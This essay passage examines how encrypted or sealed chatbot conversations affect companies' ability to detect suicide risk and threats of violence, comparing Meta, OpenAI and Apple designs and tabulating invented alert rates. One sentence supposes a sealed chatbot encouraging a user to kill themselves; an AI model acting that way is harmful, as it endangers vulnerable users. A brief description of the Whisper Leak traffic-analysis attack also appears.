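Encrypted chatbot conversations can still leave clues about their subject. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that guesses the subject from the size and timing of the encrypted data packets. Someone watching the network could use it to look for conversations about one chosen topic. Several companies, including OpenAI, have since added random padding to disguise the pattern.

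### When the company cannot read a cry for help

OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts and its referrals to the police both depend on reviewers, who could not assess a conversation that only the user could read.

A sealed chatbot can still respond to what a user tells it. ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* reports that Incognito Chat refuses some questions and redirects other conversations. Software inside the sealed environment could also detect suicidal intent, show a crisis line number and send out an anonymous count of referrals. Together, these steps should satisfy most of the state detection laws. Meta does not say in its announcement whether Incognito Chat takes them.

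It is harder to show that the detection works, because a company that cannot read a sample of real conversations cannot measure how many people its detector misses. Yet some states require "evidence-based" methods. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise a chatbot when the company cannot read its conversations. Outsiders can still test it with invented prompts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens. These tests can find serious faults, but probably not the ones that appear only after months of conversation with a particular person.

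If a sealed chatbot encouraged someone to kill themselves, the family might have no record of it, because Meta would have no logs to produce and the phone would have deleted its copy. Robbins's main objection to an AI privilege, that it would mostly protect companies, applies here too. Sealing conversations may benefit companies as well as users, since a company that cannot read a threat also has a good defence if somebody later sues it for failing to warn the police.

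OpenAI has said it plans to make conversations more private while still checking for serious risks. Its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that the company was developing features to keep data private even from its employees, but that the most critical risks might still go to human reviewers. Two months later, the company announced plans for "client-side encryption", which would make messages "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". In the same announcement, quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025), it said that automated systems would look for safety problems and that people might review threats to someone's life.

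Both statements can be true only if the detector can unlock a conversation. Users would then have privacy from OpenAI until the detector flagged them. Since most flags for a rare danger can be false, most of the unlocked conversations might belong to people who were never at risk. OpenAI does not appear to have released this kind of encryption for ChatGPT. One obstacle is that features such as long-term memory need access to users' data, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) noted.

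### Sending only the alert

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system for businesses that looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity but not the text. The customer investigates and can choose to share more. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

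Anthropic, by contrast, initially required businesses that used its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported, though it soon planned to let them store the data themselves. Private Safety Processing changes who holds the retained information, but some must still be retained because, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia pointed out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), no system can detect behaviour over time without it.

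The system deals with misuse by business customers rather than distress among ChatGPT's users, but a therapy app could use something similar. The app's clinicians would hold the conversations, and OpenAI would receive only an alert such as "self-harm, severe". OpenAI's staff would still see the inference, though not the details behind it. If OpenAI stored the alert with an identifier for the user, litigants and police could ask for it.

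Someone using a chatbot alone has no clinicians to receive the case, so the person in crisis would be the one holding the key and investigating the alert.

### Letting the user decide

Apple faced a similar problem with nude pictures in children's messages. Its Communication Safety feature checks images on the child's device, blurs those that seem to contain nudity, and offers the child a way to contact a trusted adult. Apple does not see the pictures. In 2021 it dropped a plan to notify the parents of younger children automatically, after critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive or intolerant parents.

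A chatbot could do the same for distress. Software on the phone would detect a possible crisis, show a helpline and offer to send a short message to a friend. No company would need to read the conversation or store a flag. But many people will decline the offer, including some of those in the greatest danger.

That drawback can be estimated using the example of a million users, 1,500 of whom are at risk. Suppose that the phone's smaller model has a sensitivity of 70% instead of 90% and the same 99% specificity, and that 30% of the people it correctly flags agree to send the message, as do 1% of those it flags by mistake. These percentages are invented, and the comparison is with the earlier example in which the company reviews every flag.

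| | Company reviews flags | User decides |
|---|---|---|
| People whose conversations staff read | 11,335 | 0 |
| Justified alerts | 1,215 | 315 |
| Unjustified alerts | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| People at risk without an alert | 285 | 1,185 |

About three quarters of the alerts that users send would be justified, compared with just over half of those the company sends. But four times as many people at risk would go without an alert. This difference somewhat overstates the loss, because the phone would still show a helpline to 1,050 of the 1,500, and a friend may take a message more seriously if the person chose to send it.

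Users could also choose, while they are well, to have the phone alert a particular friend without asking again. This would reach people who refuse help during a crisis. It would also send more false alarms, since no reviewer would check the alerts, and it would help only those who had set it up.

These designs don't work for threats to other people, because someone planning a school shooting will not choose to warn the school, whereas a suicidal person may want help. A company that seals its conversations has almost no chance of reporting a would-be shooter unless its detector can unlock those conversations. The case for letting staff read flagged conversations is therefore much stronger for violence than for suicide, although false flags are an even bigger problem for violence.

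It would also be difficult to keep children out of sealed chats. Altman put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy, which would justify excluding them, but OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from what they talk about, and it could not do that if it couldn't read the conversations. It would have to estimate age on the user's phone or ask for identification, such as a passport, even from adults who wanted to discuss their depression without anyone knowing. Altman conceded that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy.
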